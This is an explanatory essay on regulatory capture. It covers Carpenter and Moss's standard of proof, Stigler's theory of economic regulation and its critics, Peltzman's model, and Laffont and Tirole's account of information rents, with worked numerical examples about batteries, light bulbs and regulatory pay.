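# Regulatory capture in technology regulation: information gaps, revolving doors and cooling-off rules

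## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be shown?

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. A regulator is a public body that a legislature has empowered to control an activity, such as flying aircraft, selling medicines or running a bank. Capture can occur when the regulator writes detailed rules under a broader law, supervises firms by inspecting them and reading their reports, or enforces the rules with fines, orders or the loss of a licence.

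Explanations of how regulatory capture happens often cite two conditions. One is information asymmetry, where the regulated firm knows facts that matter to a decision and the regulator does not. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2014) on the economist Jean Tirole gives the usual examples, a firm's true costs and the quality of what it delivers. It also describes how the regulator can become the firm's advocate. Both know more about the business than the government does, so they can collude to hide what they know.

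The other condition is the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The OECD's *Post-Public Employment* credits this movement with supporting a dynamic labour market and the development of skills. The usual legal response is a cooling-off period, a fixed time after officials leave office during which they may not do certain work, such as contacting their old agency for a client. According to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, 75% of OECD member countries had cooling-off rules in 2025, up from 70% in 2022. Only 14% tracked whether former ministers moved into sectors they had regulated.

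### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, one bad decision is not enough to show capture, nor is a rule that benefits an industry that did nothing to obtain it. Labour unions or activists could in principle capture a regulator too, but Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand for the most common case.

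"The public interest" is an awkward term to define. Some people would measure it by what democratic majorities and their representatives repeatedly choose, others by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Carpenter and Moss do not pick between these. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, points out that the term is easy to abuse because almost any policy can be presented as serving the public. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose of the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This standard is more practical because judges already compare agency decisions with statutes, but it fails where an industry got its wishes written into the statute.

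It helps to separate capture of the law from capture of the agency. A law is captured when the legislature passes it to serve the industry. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 theory made capture famous, relied on examples of this kind, such as state limits on the weight of trucks. An agency is captured when the law is sound but the officials who apply it lean towards the industry. A cooling-off period for inspectors might help with capture of the agency but would do nothing about capture of the law.

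Capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. Established firms sometimes want more, because a costly licence keeps out new competitors. At other times they want less, and Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms make rules or enforcement weaker than legislators intended or the public interest requires. In their book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that pressure to cut regulation back is now probably much more common than pressure to extend it.

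The means of capture also vary. A firm may offer campaign contributions or future jobs, or threaten a regulator with lawsuits and political trouble. Cultural capture is influence that works without favours or threats, because regulators share the outlook, background or social circle of the people they regulate. An official influenced in this way may sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the country.

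How much harm capture does is a separate matter, and here Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity at all, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. Under weak capture the regulation still helps, but less than it should. Moss and Carpenter express this in simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η (the Greek letter eta) the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Capture is strong when

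B − K − C < η

and weak when C is too small to push the total below that line. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million a year and costs $60 million, and set η at zero. If industry influence wastes $15 million of the benefit, the public is still $25 million ahead and the capture is weak. If it wastes $50 million, the public is $10 million worse off than with no rule, and the capture is strong.

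If the same rule had brought benefits of only $62 million, a loss of $5 million would have been enough to make the capture strong. "Strong" therefore describes the net benefit left for the public, and a regulator can be under heavy industry influence and still do more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. A finding of strong capture is an argument for abolishing or replacing an agency, while a finding of weak capture is an argument for fixing it.

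### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture. The accuser must first state what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone else could prove the statement wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

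Most accusations fail the last requirement. Reasoning backwards from who gained, as Stigler recommended, skips it. Moss and Decker argue in *Capturing History* (2014) that this is circular, because a historian who uses the theory to infer what an industry intended cannot then count the inference as evidence for the theory. Their test case is the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers treated this as a classic example of established stations shutting out competition. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, the two researchers found essentially no evidence of capture. They found no record of broadcasters exerting improper influence, and every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the refusal, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

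Each step is hard even for a diligent investigator, as Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Anyone can observe lobbying, but measuring its influence requires knowing what the regulator would have done without it, which nobody observes. Benefit is also hard to establish. If an industry persuades a regulator to replace rules costing tens of billions of dollars with rules costing billions, it has done better than it might have, but it still pays billions more than it would without regulation. And if the original rules would have cost far more than they were worth, the public may have lost nothing.

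A standard this high will miss real cases, because firms have every reason not to write their intentions down. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently the bigger problem. They think the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard is the old Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market, but even there, firm proof that industry action caused the policy is missing.

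Some evidence supports their worry about false diagnoses. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and asked the interest groups involved whether the process had been captured. She gave them all the same definition, but groups that had taken part in the same rulemaking still disagreed, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to answer yes. The study covers only one agency, and some of the losing groups may have been right, but an accusation from a disappointed party is still weak evidence on its own.

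How easily capture can be shown also depends on the type of decision. When a US agency writes a rule, the law generally requires it to publish a proposal and take comments, so rivals and consumer groups can see what is happening and object publicly. Engstrom thinks capture is a greater danger in smaller decisions, such as whether to bring a case against a particular firm. Capture is also harder to prove in those decisions, because they leave much less of a public trail and the courts have long declined to review an agency's choice not to enforce.

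### Other explanations that look the same

The most common evidence of capture is a match between what an industry wanted and what a regulator did. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that few studies have ruled out other reasons for the match, including the possibility that the industry and the public wanted the same thing. At least four innocent explanations are worth checking: the regulator may have had too little money or staff to do the job, its officials may have weighed the firm's case and honestly agreed with it, elected politicians may have told the officials to be lenient, or the officials may have made a mistake.

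Close contact between officials and firms does not prove capture either. Reiss (2014) objects that people who call such contact "capture" prejudge it as bad and so obscure its benefits, including the information that industry contributes to rulemaking.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States until 2010, shows that the appearance of capture can be misleading. Carrigan (2014) concedes in *Captured by Disaster* that the agency was, at first glance, perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. Staff had taken excessive gifts from oil and gas companies, and there was drug use and sexual misconduct involving employees and their industry counterparts. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

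At a seminar covered in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan argued that the agency's misconduct had largely occurred in the unit that collected oil and gas revenue. That unit was run from Colorado, while the safety regulators worked mainly near the Gulf coast. Congress, successive presidents and the public had also pressed the agency to promote energy production, and its budget had favoured revenue collection over regulation. The agency's failings did contribute to the disaster, but on this account it was partly doing what voters and their representatives wanted, rather than serving an industry that had bought it. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* (2012) similarly concludes that regulators with several missions perform worse on average, but that outside political preferences can shape their priorities, as can conflict within the agency.

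### An invented example

Suppose a regulator requires every new model of home battery to pass a fire test at an independent laboratory before it goes on sale. In March its officials meet the largest manufacturer, and in June they drop the requirement. The manufacturer wanted the change and saves money from it. An observer can therefore point to a motive, a meeting and a benefit, but this evidence falls well short of the standard for showing capture.

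An investigator would do better to start with the test. If the law requires the regulator to keep the risk of fire below a certain level, it is important to check the laboratory's records for dangerous models that the test stopped after the manufacturers' own checks had missed them. If one model in fifty was stopped this way, dropping the test probably moved policy away from the public interest. If there were none in ten years, the public may have lost nothing, and the case for capture is already weak.

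The investigator then examines the firm's part in the decision. A January memo showing that officials had already decided to end the test would be strong evidence against capture. There would be strong evidence for capture if the firm had concealed its own failure data at the March meeting, or hinted at a job for the lead official, and the June decision then repeated the firm's draft almost word for word. Even that would prove only that one decision was corrupted. To call the regulator captured, the investigator would need to find the same pattern with other rules or in other years.

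The innocent explanations call for evidence of their own.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence that points back to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | The testing budget fell, and officials dropped other tests in the same months, including some that the firm wanted to keep | The regulator had the money, or the firm had lobbied for the budget cut |
| Honest agreement | A second laboratory repeats the firm's analysis and gets the same result; the regulator's engineers had doubts about the test before March | The firm held back contrary results, and officials brushed aside warnings from their own engineers |
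| Instructions from politicians | A minister ordered the change in writing, after promising voters cheaper batteries | The minister acted at the firm's request, in return for donations |
| Plain error | Officials misread a table of test results, and restored the test once someone noticed | The mistakes keep favouring the same firm, and nobody corrects them |

Several of these can be true at once. For instance, a regulator that cannot afford its own engineers will rely more on the firm's. Honest agreement and cultural capture are the hardest to tell apart, because the official means well in both cases. Engstrom remarks that cultural capture starts to resemble an ordinary contest of ideas in which some ideas win. Carpenter and Moss respond by holding it to the same standard as every other kind of capture. They require that the resulting policy harm the public and that the firms deliberately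 set out to shape how officials think. In the battery case, a planned campaign of sponsored conferences and research to persuade officials that fire tests were outdated could meet the second condition, even if the official was sincere.

### Why technology is a hard case

New technology makes almost every part of showing capture harder. When products change every few months, a test that made sense last year may be useless now, so there is no settled account of what the public interest required against which to measure a shift in regulation. When a regulator drops a test, it is hard to tell whether the test was obsolete or just inconvenient to industry.

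The second laboratory in the battery example may not exist either, because in a young field most of the people who understand a product may work for the companies that make it. Outside experts can have ties too. In ProMarket, Carpenter cautions that universities increasingly depend on corporate and government money, which can make academics less independent judges of policy. Where a few very large firms dominate, an investigator has few competing firms to ask for a different account and few comparable companies to look at when checking whether one got special treatment.

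These conditions can also make regulators look captured when they are not. Moss and Carpenter draw on a theoretical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of a complex field need specialised information that only business has. Their decisions then tend to favour industry even when they are trying to serve the public, and the result can still be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. An industry-friendly record is therefore weaker evidence of capture in a technical field than elsewhere, although firms can exploit the regulators' dependence on them. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as an exception because, although the field is highly technical, regulation itself brings in enough information to overcome the problem.

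## What did George Stigler claim, and how much of it has held up?

For much of the twentieth century, most economists thought that governments regulated industries to correct market failures, such as monopoly prices. George Stigler of the University of Chicago came to doubt this after he and Claire Friedland published a study of electricity regulation in 1962, which found no sign that it had lowered prices for consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, he offered an explanation of why regulation existed and lasted if it did not do its job.

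The electricity result was wrong. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues report in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection of essays on the article, that later research found regulation had kept electricity prices down. Stigler was slow to give up the idea that regulation has little effect. Sam Peltzman, his doctoral student in those years, found that federal deposit insurance had sharply reduced the number of new banks. In a recollection quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman says Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". Peltzman never found a different one, and Stigler eventually relented. By 1971 Stigler believed that regulation does have effects, but that the industry is the one that gains from them.

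Stigler's central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In his view, both the content of the rules and the way officials apply them mainly serve the industry's interests. He admitted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the businesses they cover, but he thought these were exceptions. His method, which mattered as much as the claim, was to treat regulation as a product that industries buy and politicians sell, and to ask what each side gets.

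### What an industry can gain from the state

The state can compel people, which even the richest company cannot do. It can tax them and control what they produce or where they ship it, all without their consent. Stigler listed four favours an industry might seek from this power: a subsidy, control over the entry of new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices.

A subsidy is the most obvious favour, and American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968. But cash attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler used this to explain why the oil industry had obtained limits on imports instead of a cash subsidy. The limits cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every company that opened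 a new refinery.

He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board was created in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though they hauled far more freight and thousands of truckers applied for certificates every year.

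Limits on substitutes work in a similar way. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine, and also to encourage bread, because people who buy bread buy butter. Price-fixing is useful even to an industry that already controls entry. Licensed trucking firms can still add trucks and undercut each other, so they need someone with legal authority to hold prices up.

Stigler thought that politics keeps an industry from getting regulation in its most profitable form. Small firms have votes and friends in the legislature, so they usually get more than their size would earn them in a market. When the government first allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%. Legal procedure also causes delays, and outsiders get a say, as when a town fights to keep an unprofitable railway line.

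### Why a small group can beat a large one

In return for these favours, an industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. The resources may be campaign contributions, help with fund-raising or jobs for party workers. Stigler also guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because every business needs a lawyer. A business can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, but it would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

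Stigler also had to explain why the public puts up with this, since consumers have far more votes than any industry. His explanation starts with how little each voter has at stake in any single policy. Learning about oil quotas takes time, and one vote will not change them, so most people sensibly never learn. He combined this with an argument that the economist Mancur Olson had set out in 1965. When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to let the others contribute. This temptation is harder to overcome in a large group than in a small one.

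Suppose ten firms make all the light bulbs in a country of 20 million households and ask for a rule that keeps out imports. The rule would cost each household $3 a year, or $60 million in total. The firms would gain $40 million, or $4 million each, and the other $20 million would be lost because domestic bulbs cost more to make.

A household that wanted to fight the rule might need an hour to read about it and write to its representative. If an hour is worth $20, that is almost seven times what the household could save, and one letter would probably make no difference. A firm with $4 million a year at stake can afford a full-time lobbyist.

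Suppose that a serious campaign for or against the rule costs $2 million a year. One firm could pay for it alone and still come out $2 million ahead. The households would need to put in only ten cents each, but every household would do better to keep its money and hope that the others pay. Collecting the money would probably also cost more than ten cents per household. So the firms get their rule, although the households lose more than the firms gain.

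Stigler knew that this part of his theory was incomplete. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he offered only "plausible conjectures", such as that an industry with fewer, larger firms can put more into a campaign. But he thought a very small industry might be unable to afford political campaigns, unless it was concentrated in a thinly populated district where its votes counted for a lot.

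### The evidence from trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. One was the weight limit for trucks, which every American state had set by the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking freight from the railways, especially over short distances, so he expected railways to want strict limits where their average haul was short. Farmers owned nearly a million trucks and wanted generous limits. He also expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks, because the public would worry less about damage.

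Stigler ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with each of several factors when the others stay the same. The table gives his estimates of how the weight limit varied with each factor.

| | Four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
|---|---|---|
| One more farm truck per 1,000 farm workers | 34 pounds higher | 44 pounds higher |
| One more mile in the average rail haul | 29 pounds higher | 79 pounds higher |
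| One more percentage point of highways with a good surface | 264 pounds higher | 253 pounds higher, but not statistically significant |
| Share of the variation between states explained (R-squared) | 0.502 | 0.243 |

All the estimates are in the direction Stigler expected. Together, the three factors account for about half of the differences between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler called all three statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance, but the road-quality estimate for six-wheel trucks has a t-value of 1.15, well below the usual threshold of about 2.

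A bigger problem is that the same pattern could appear without any railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat Carpenter's alternative explanation. In a thinly populated state, trains carry goods further, so the average haul is long. Heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety would allow them. In addition, road quality, one of Stigler's three factors, measures a public concern rather than an industry's interest.

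Stigler's best evidence on trucks may be a detail outside the regression. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. The difference is hard to explain on safety grounds.

Stigler's second test was of occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise an occupation without the state's permission. He took eleven occupations, from barbers and embalmers to lawyers and physicians, and looked up the year each state first licensed them. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it made up a larger share of the workforce, because it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, because they could organise more easily.

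The results were weak. Of the 22 estimates, two for each occupation, nine were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Many of the other 13 went against his prediction. The two factors explained a third of the differences between states for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers. Stigler acknowledged that the results were "not robust" and attributed this partly to crude data. For example, he used the number of barbers in each state in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing barbers by 1910.

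Stigler also found that licensed professions had higher average incomes than unlicensed ones in 1960, at $8,741 a year against $5,768. But a licence can raise incomes by keeping competitors out, and Stigler simply assumed that the licensed professions had earned more beforehand. He concluded that the comparison gave "a modicum of additional support" to his theory, which seems about right. Carrigan and Coglianese add that licensing may protect customers who cannot judge quality for themselves. In that case, a state with many practitioners and large cities would have had more reason to license early, even if the occupation had no political influence.

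### Peltzman's balance between producers and consumers

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's theory into a formal model. He argued that the winning group's gain is limited because a bigger gain provokes more opposition, which takes resources to quiet. Stigler's article, by contrast, can leave the impression that one group wins and everyone else loses.

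The model has a politician who sets an industry's price and wants as much political support as possible. Producers give more support when their profits are higher, and consumers give less when prices are higher. Write p for the price, π for the industry's profit and M for the politician's total support. The politician should keep raising the price until the support lost from angry consumers equals the support gained from grateful producers:

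−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The left side is the support that a small price rise loses among consumers. The right side is the support that a dollar of extra profit brings, multiplied by the extra profit the price rise creates. At the monopoly price, profit is already at its maximum, so a slightly higher price adds nothing and the right side is zero. Consumers still mind the higher price, so the left side is above zero. The politician therefore does best with a price below the monopoly price.

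Suppose an industry makes a product for $10 a unit. It could sell 20 million units at that price, and it loses a million sales for every dollar it adds. Suppose also that the politician gains one point of support for each $1 million of profit and loses eight points among consumers for each dollar added to the price.

| Price | Profit, and so support from producers | Support lost among consumers | Balance |
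|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $14 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| $16 | 84 | 48 | 36 |
| $18 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| $20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The firms want a price of $20, and consumers want $10. The politician chooses $16, because the last four dollars would add only $16 million to profits but would lose 32 points among consumers. The industry still does much better than under competition. If consumers became better organised and the loss rose from eight points per dollar to twelve, the politician would choose $14.

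Moot (2004), in *Economic Theories of Regulation and Electricity Restructuring*, compares three of the model's predictions about regulators with the American electricity industry. The first is that regulators soften large price swings, shielding customers when prices jump and producers when business is bad. The second is that they spread benefits over several groups instead of giving everything to one. The third is that they keep prices similar across customers even when some cost more to serve, so that customers who are cheap to serve subsidise those who are expensive. Moot, a lawyer who represented electric utilities, found that much of what had happened in the industry fitted these predictions, though he called the theory's predictive power modest.

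Peltzman's version is more believable than Stigler's but also harder to prove wrong. It can explain both a regulator who favours the industry and one who favours consumers, since the politician may have faced different pressures in each case. To test it, a researcher needs a measure of those pressures that does not come from the policy itself.

### Deregulation, and rules that industry fought

Within a few years of Stigler's article, the American government began to dismantle the kind of regulation he had described. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it removed many controls on prices and entry in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications. If these controls existed to protect established firms, it is not obvious why politicians removed them.

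Peltzman (1989) re-examined the theory in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*. According to Moot's summary, he argued that regulation had in most cases stopped producing extra profits, so producers no longer had a reason to defend it. According to *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, a book chapter on transport deregulation, the theory can explain the deregulation of railways and air cargo, where the industry wanted the change, but not of passenger airlines or trucking.

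In his essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman describes working on freight reform for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers in 1970–71. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against reform, while the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which would have gained from it, did not actively lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, told the officials to drop the idea. Most House members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the lobbying had frightened many of them.

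Up to this point the story fits Stigler's article. But in 1975 President Ford made transport deregulation a top priority, and within five years everything on the 1971 list had become law. Peltzman argues that the old system had become too expensive to keep. Inflation was rising, which made lower freight prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt railway. He concedes that economists still have no good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

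Electricity deregulation gives a clearer idea of when a large group can beat an industry. In the late 1990s, 24 states let new companies sell power to customers who had been tied to one utility. Most utilities opposed this at first. Moot argues that voters could easily see what they were losing, because market prices were far below regulated ones and almost every voter buys electricity. In 2000 and 2001 California's new market collapsed, with soaring prices and blackouts, and the price gap disappeared in most regions. No state adopted the reform after 2000, although by then the utilities supported it, so politicians had again followed voters rather than the industry.

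Stigler's theory also fits poorly with the growth of rules on pollution, worker safety and consumer products in the 1970s, which industry fought. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the White House from 2009 to 2012, gives later examples in the same collection. One is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein calls Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" simply false. He is hardly neutral, since he helped make the rules he lists, but the carmakers' opposition is documented.

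A firm can still fight a rule and later profit from it. Carpenter points out in his essay that the established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though they stood to gain most from them. A safety test that costs millions is easier for a large company to afford than for a new one. Industry opposition is therefore good evidence that the industry did not acquire a rule, but weaker evidence of who benefits from it.

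Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler overstated his case, but they defend him against the crudest reading, that business always wins. He never wrote that, and in his article he said large industries do not get everything they want. They also criticise him for treating legislators and agency officials alike, although they face different pressures. The distinction matters for explaining deregulation, because legislators can change a law over the objections of an industry that has great influence with the agency.

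Fifty years on, Peltzman distinguishes between how regulation starts and how it works afterwards. He thinks Stigler was often wrong about the start, because industry frequently, and perhaps usually, resists new regulation. But once an agency exists, the industry deals with it every week, while most of the public has moved on. Peltzman cites the American bank rules of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer but brought high paperwork costs, and many smaller banks have since disappeared. He no longer defends the idea that agencies exist only to enrich the industry, but he does argue that officials will always hear the industry's case and take it seriously, and that any other group has to organise to get the same attention.

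This claim is much weaker than the one Stigler made in 1971, and much better supported. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, what it describes counts as capture only if it also harms the public.

### Changing what officials are rewarded for

Stigler ended his article with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways and trucking. Economists had long complained that it favoured the railways. He thought this complaint made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that the commissioners were doing what the political system rewarded them for, so preaching to them or to the people who appointed them was pointless. The only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

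Stigler did not say how to change the rewards, and his own theory makes it look difficult, because the politicians who would have to change them depend on the industry's votes and money. Carrigan and Coglianese remark that his ending leaves readers wondering whether there is any realistic way out.

The advice also assumes that officials respond mainly to rewards. Carrigan and Coglianese note that some people join an agency because they believe in its work. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in his essay for the anniversary collection, adds that many bad policies come from ideology, ignorance or a mission that is too narrow. His example is American drug regulators' decision to pause one Covid-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clots in about seven million doses. He thinks the regulators feared blame for a few deaths from the vaccine more than for thousands of extra infections. Cutting ties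 with industry would not have helped in that case, though better incentives might have.

Stigler's advice points towards limits on the revolving door when the reward is a future job with a regulated firm, and researchers have since tested whether such jobs change what officials do. In a less famous part of his article, he wrote that politics would better reflect weakly held preferences if citizens could learn about policies more easily. Moot reaches the same conclusion from the electricity case and argues that governments should collect and publish more information about what regulation costs. In the light-bulb example, a newspaper that printed the $3 figure on its front page would save each household most of its hour of reading. But households would still have only $3 each to lose, so someone would still have to organise them.

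## How does a regulator's lack of information help the firms it regulates?

A regulator often has to ask a firm what its product costs to make, and the firm may gain from giving a misleading answer or none at all. Economists call this gain an information rent, the extra profit that a firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its true costs or risks. Peltzman's model, by contrast, assumes that the politician who sets a price already knows what the product costs to make.

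### The price of an honest report

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988; journal version 1991) worked out when a firm could use part of its information rent to buy a regulator's silence. In their model, a monopoly firm does work that the public needs, and Congress decides how much to pay it. Congress lacks the time and expertise to investigate the firm, so an agency investigates and reports back.

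The firm knows whether its technology is low-cost or high-cost. The agency finds proof of the true cost with probability p, which depends on the agency's budget, and otherwise finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, so the only way it can lie to Congress is to say it found nothing when it did find proof.

A firm whose costs really are high has no use for this lie, because Congress pays it just enough to cover its costs in any case. A low-cost firm does, because it can then pose as a high-cost firm and collect the higher payment. Four symbols are enough to work out what keeps the agency honest:

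- Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the information rent, which the low-cost firm gains if the agency keeps quiet.
- λ (lambda) is the extra cost of passing a favour. It costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something that the agency values at one dollar.
- s* is the lowest income for which the agency will do its job. Congress pays this when the agency reports nothing.
- s₁ is the income that Congress pays when the agency proves that the firm's costs are low.

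Favours are worth less to officials than they cost firms because firms seldom pay in cash. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, friendly relations, an absence of public criticism, and help for politicians who have influence over the agency. A favour that costs a firm $2 may be worth only $1 to an official because cash would be more useful, the favour could lead to punishment, or accepting it offends the official's sense of public service.

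An agency that hides its proof gives up s₁ − s*. To buy its silence, the firm must make up this loss, at a cost of (1 + λ)(s₁ − s*). The firm has nothing to gain from trying if the cost is at least as large as the rent:

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s*) ≥ Φ

Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives the reward that an honest report must earn:

s₁ − s* ≥ Φ ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose a firm can do a job for $80,000 but claims it costs $100,000. If the agency keeps quiet, Congress pays the full claim and the firm keeps the difference, so the firm's gain, Φ, is $20,000. If a favour loses half its value in passing from the firm to the agency, λ is 1. Even if the firm gave up its entire gain, the agency would receive only $10,000 of value, so a reward of at least $10,000 keeps its report honest. With a $10,000 reward, Congress pays $90,000 in total and saves $10,000.

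Congress can also reduce what a low-cost firm gains by hiding its costs. Under a fixed payment of $100,000, a firm that spends $80,000 keeps $20,000. Congress could instead repay the firm's recorded costs and add half of any saving below $100,000. The same firm would then receive $90,000 and keep $10,000, and the reward for honesty would need to be only $5,000.

| Value that a favour loses on the way | Reward needed if the firm keeps all savings | Reward needed if the firm keeps half |
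|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Half (λ = 1) | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Three quarters (λ = 3) | $5,000 | $2,500 |

Sharing the savings gives firms less reason to make them. Suppose a firm whose true costs are $100,000 could save $6,000 through extra work that its managers would do for at least $4,000. The firm does the work if it keeps the whole saving, but not if it keeps only $3,000. In that case society loses $2,000, the difference between the $6,000 saving and the $4,000 the managers would need.

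The full model expresses this through effort. Let e be the effort that Congress asks of a high-cost firm, ψ(e) (psi) what that effort costs its managers, and Δβ (delta beta) the gap in unit cost between the two technologies. A low-cost firm can reach the same recorded cost with less effort, e − Δβ, so its rent is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Each extra unit of effort, e, is harder than the last, so the rent grows with e. When the agency has reported nothing, Congress therefore asks for less effort from a firm that claims high costs. It accepts some waste to reduce the rent and the temptation that the rent creates.

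In this model Congress always removes the temptation, so the firm and the regulator never exchange favours. The public still pays for the rewards and the waste, so a regulator that has done no favours may still be costly to keep honest. The absence of favours also makes the theory hard to test. Congress would weaken the firm's incentives somewhat even if every agency were honest, to limit the firm's rent, and Laffont and Tirole offer no data to separate this motive from preventing capture.

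In their account, unlike Stigler's, a group can influence the agency only if it gains from keeping Congress ignorant. Consumers who want plenty of a cheap product gain when Congress knows the truth, so they have no reason to pay the agency to stay silent. An environmental group that wants less production, because production pollutes, gains from Congress's ignorance, since an uninformed Congress accepts lower output. In the model, a better organised environmental group even increases the firm's rent. This can change if the public could do without the product, because Congress could then refuse to pay for high-cost production, and a low-cost firm would gain nothing by posing as a high-cost one.

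The reward is the weakest part of the model as a guide to policy. Congress can cut an agency's budget or hold an embarrassing investigation, but it rarely pays officials for each report. Real evidence is also seldom as clear as the proof in the model, and a bonus for finding low costs would tempt officials to exaggerate. Obstructing favours may be easier than rewarding officials. A cooling-off period does this when the favour is a future job, because it raises λ.

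### When the firm chooses what to show

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the official learns the truth and hides it in return for a favour from the firm. An official who sees only what the firm hands over may have nothing to hide, so the firm doesn't need to offer a favour. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation for the Canadian research institute Mila, Von Knebel warns that firms can share only selected evidence, leaving regulators to decide on that basis.

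A battery maker might, for example, run ten fire tests and submit only the seven that went well. Every figure it sends is true. An official who knows there were ten tests can ask for the other three or assume they went badly, but one who does not will probably take the seven at face value, however skilled or honest.

If firms disclose information selectively, a regulator's mistakes should favour the firm most often on facts that only the firm can measure, and should become less frequent once someone else measures them too. The evidence comes mainly from investigations after something has gone wrong, because successful concealment leaves little trace. Von Knebel cites, for example, the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose critical safety problems went unnoticed while the regulator relied heavily on the manufacturer.

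A remedy here is to make firms register each test before they run it and hand over all the results, with penalties for leaving any out. The regulator also needs enough money to repeat some of the tests. Paying officials for honest reports would not help with this problem.

### Help that busy officials accept

Firms can also offer to do some of the government's work. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbying as a "matching grant" of policy information, political intelligence and labour to selected legislators. A matching grant adds to what the recipient already spends on a cause. A legislator who wants to help an industry may have too few staff to study the issue or draft a bill. A lobbyist who supplies the research and the draft helps that legislator get more done.

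In this theory, the bias comes from the uneven supply of help, so no legislator has to change their mind or sell a vote. A legislator who cares about tenants may be just as sincere as one who cares about banks, but banks can send a team of analysts to help and tenants cannot. The theory also implies that lobbyists will spend their time on legislators who already agree with them, whereas someone buying votes would concentrate on the undecided.

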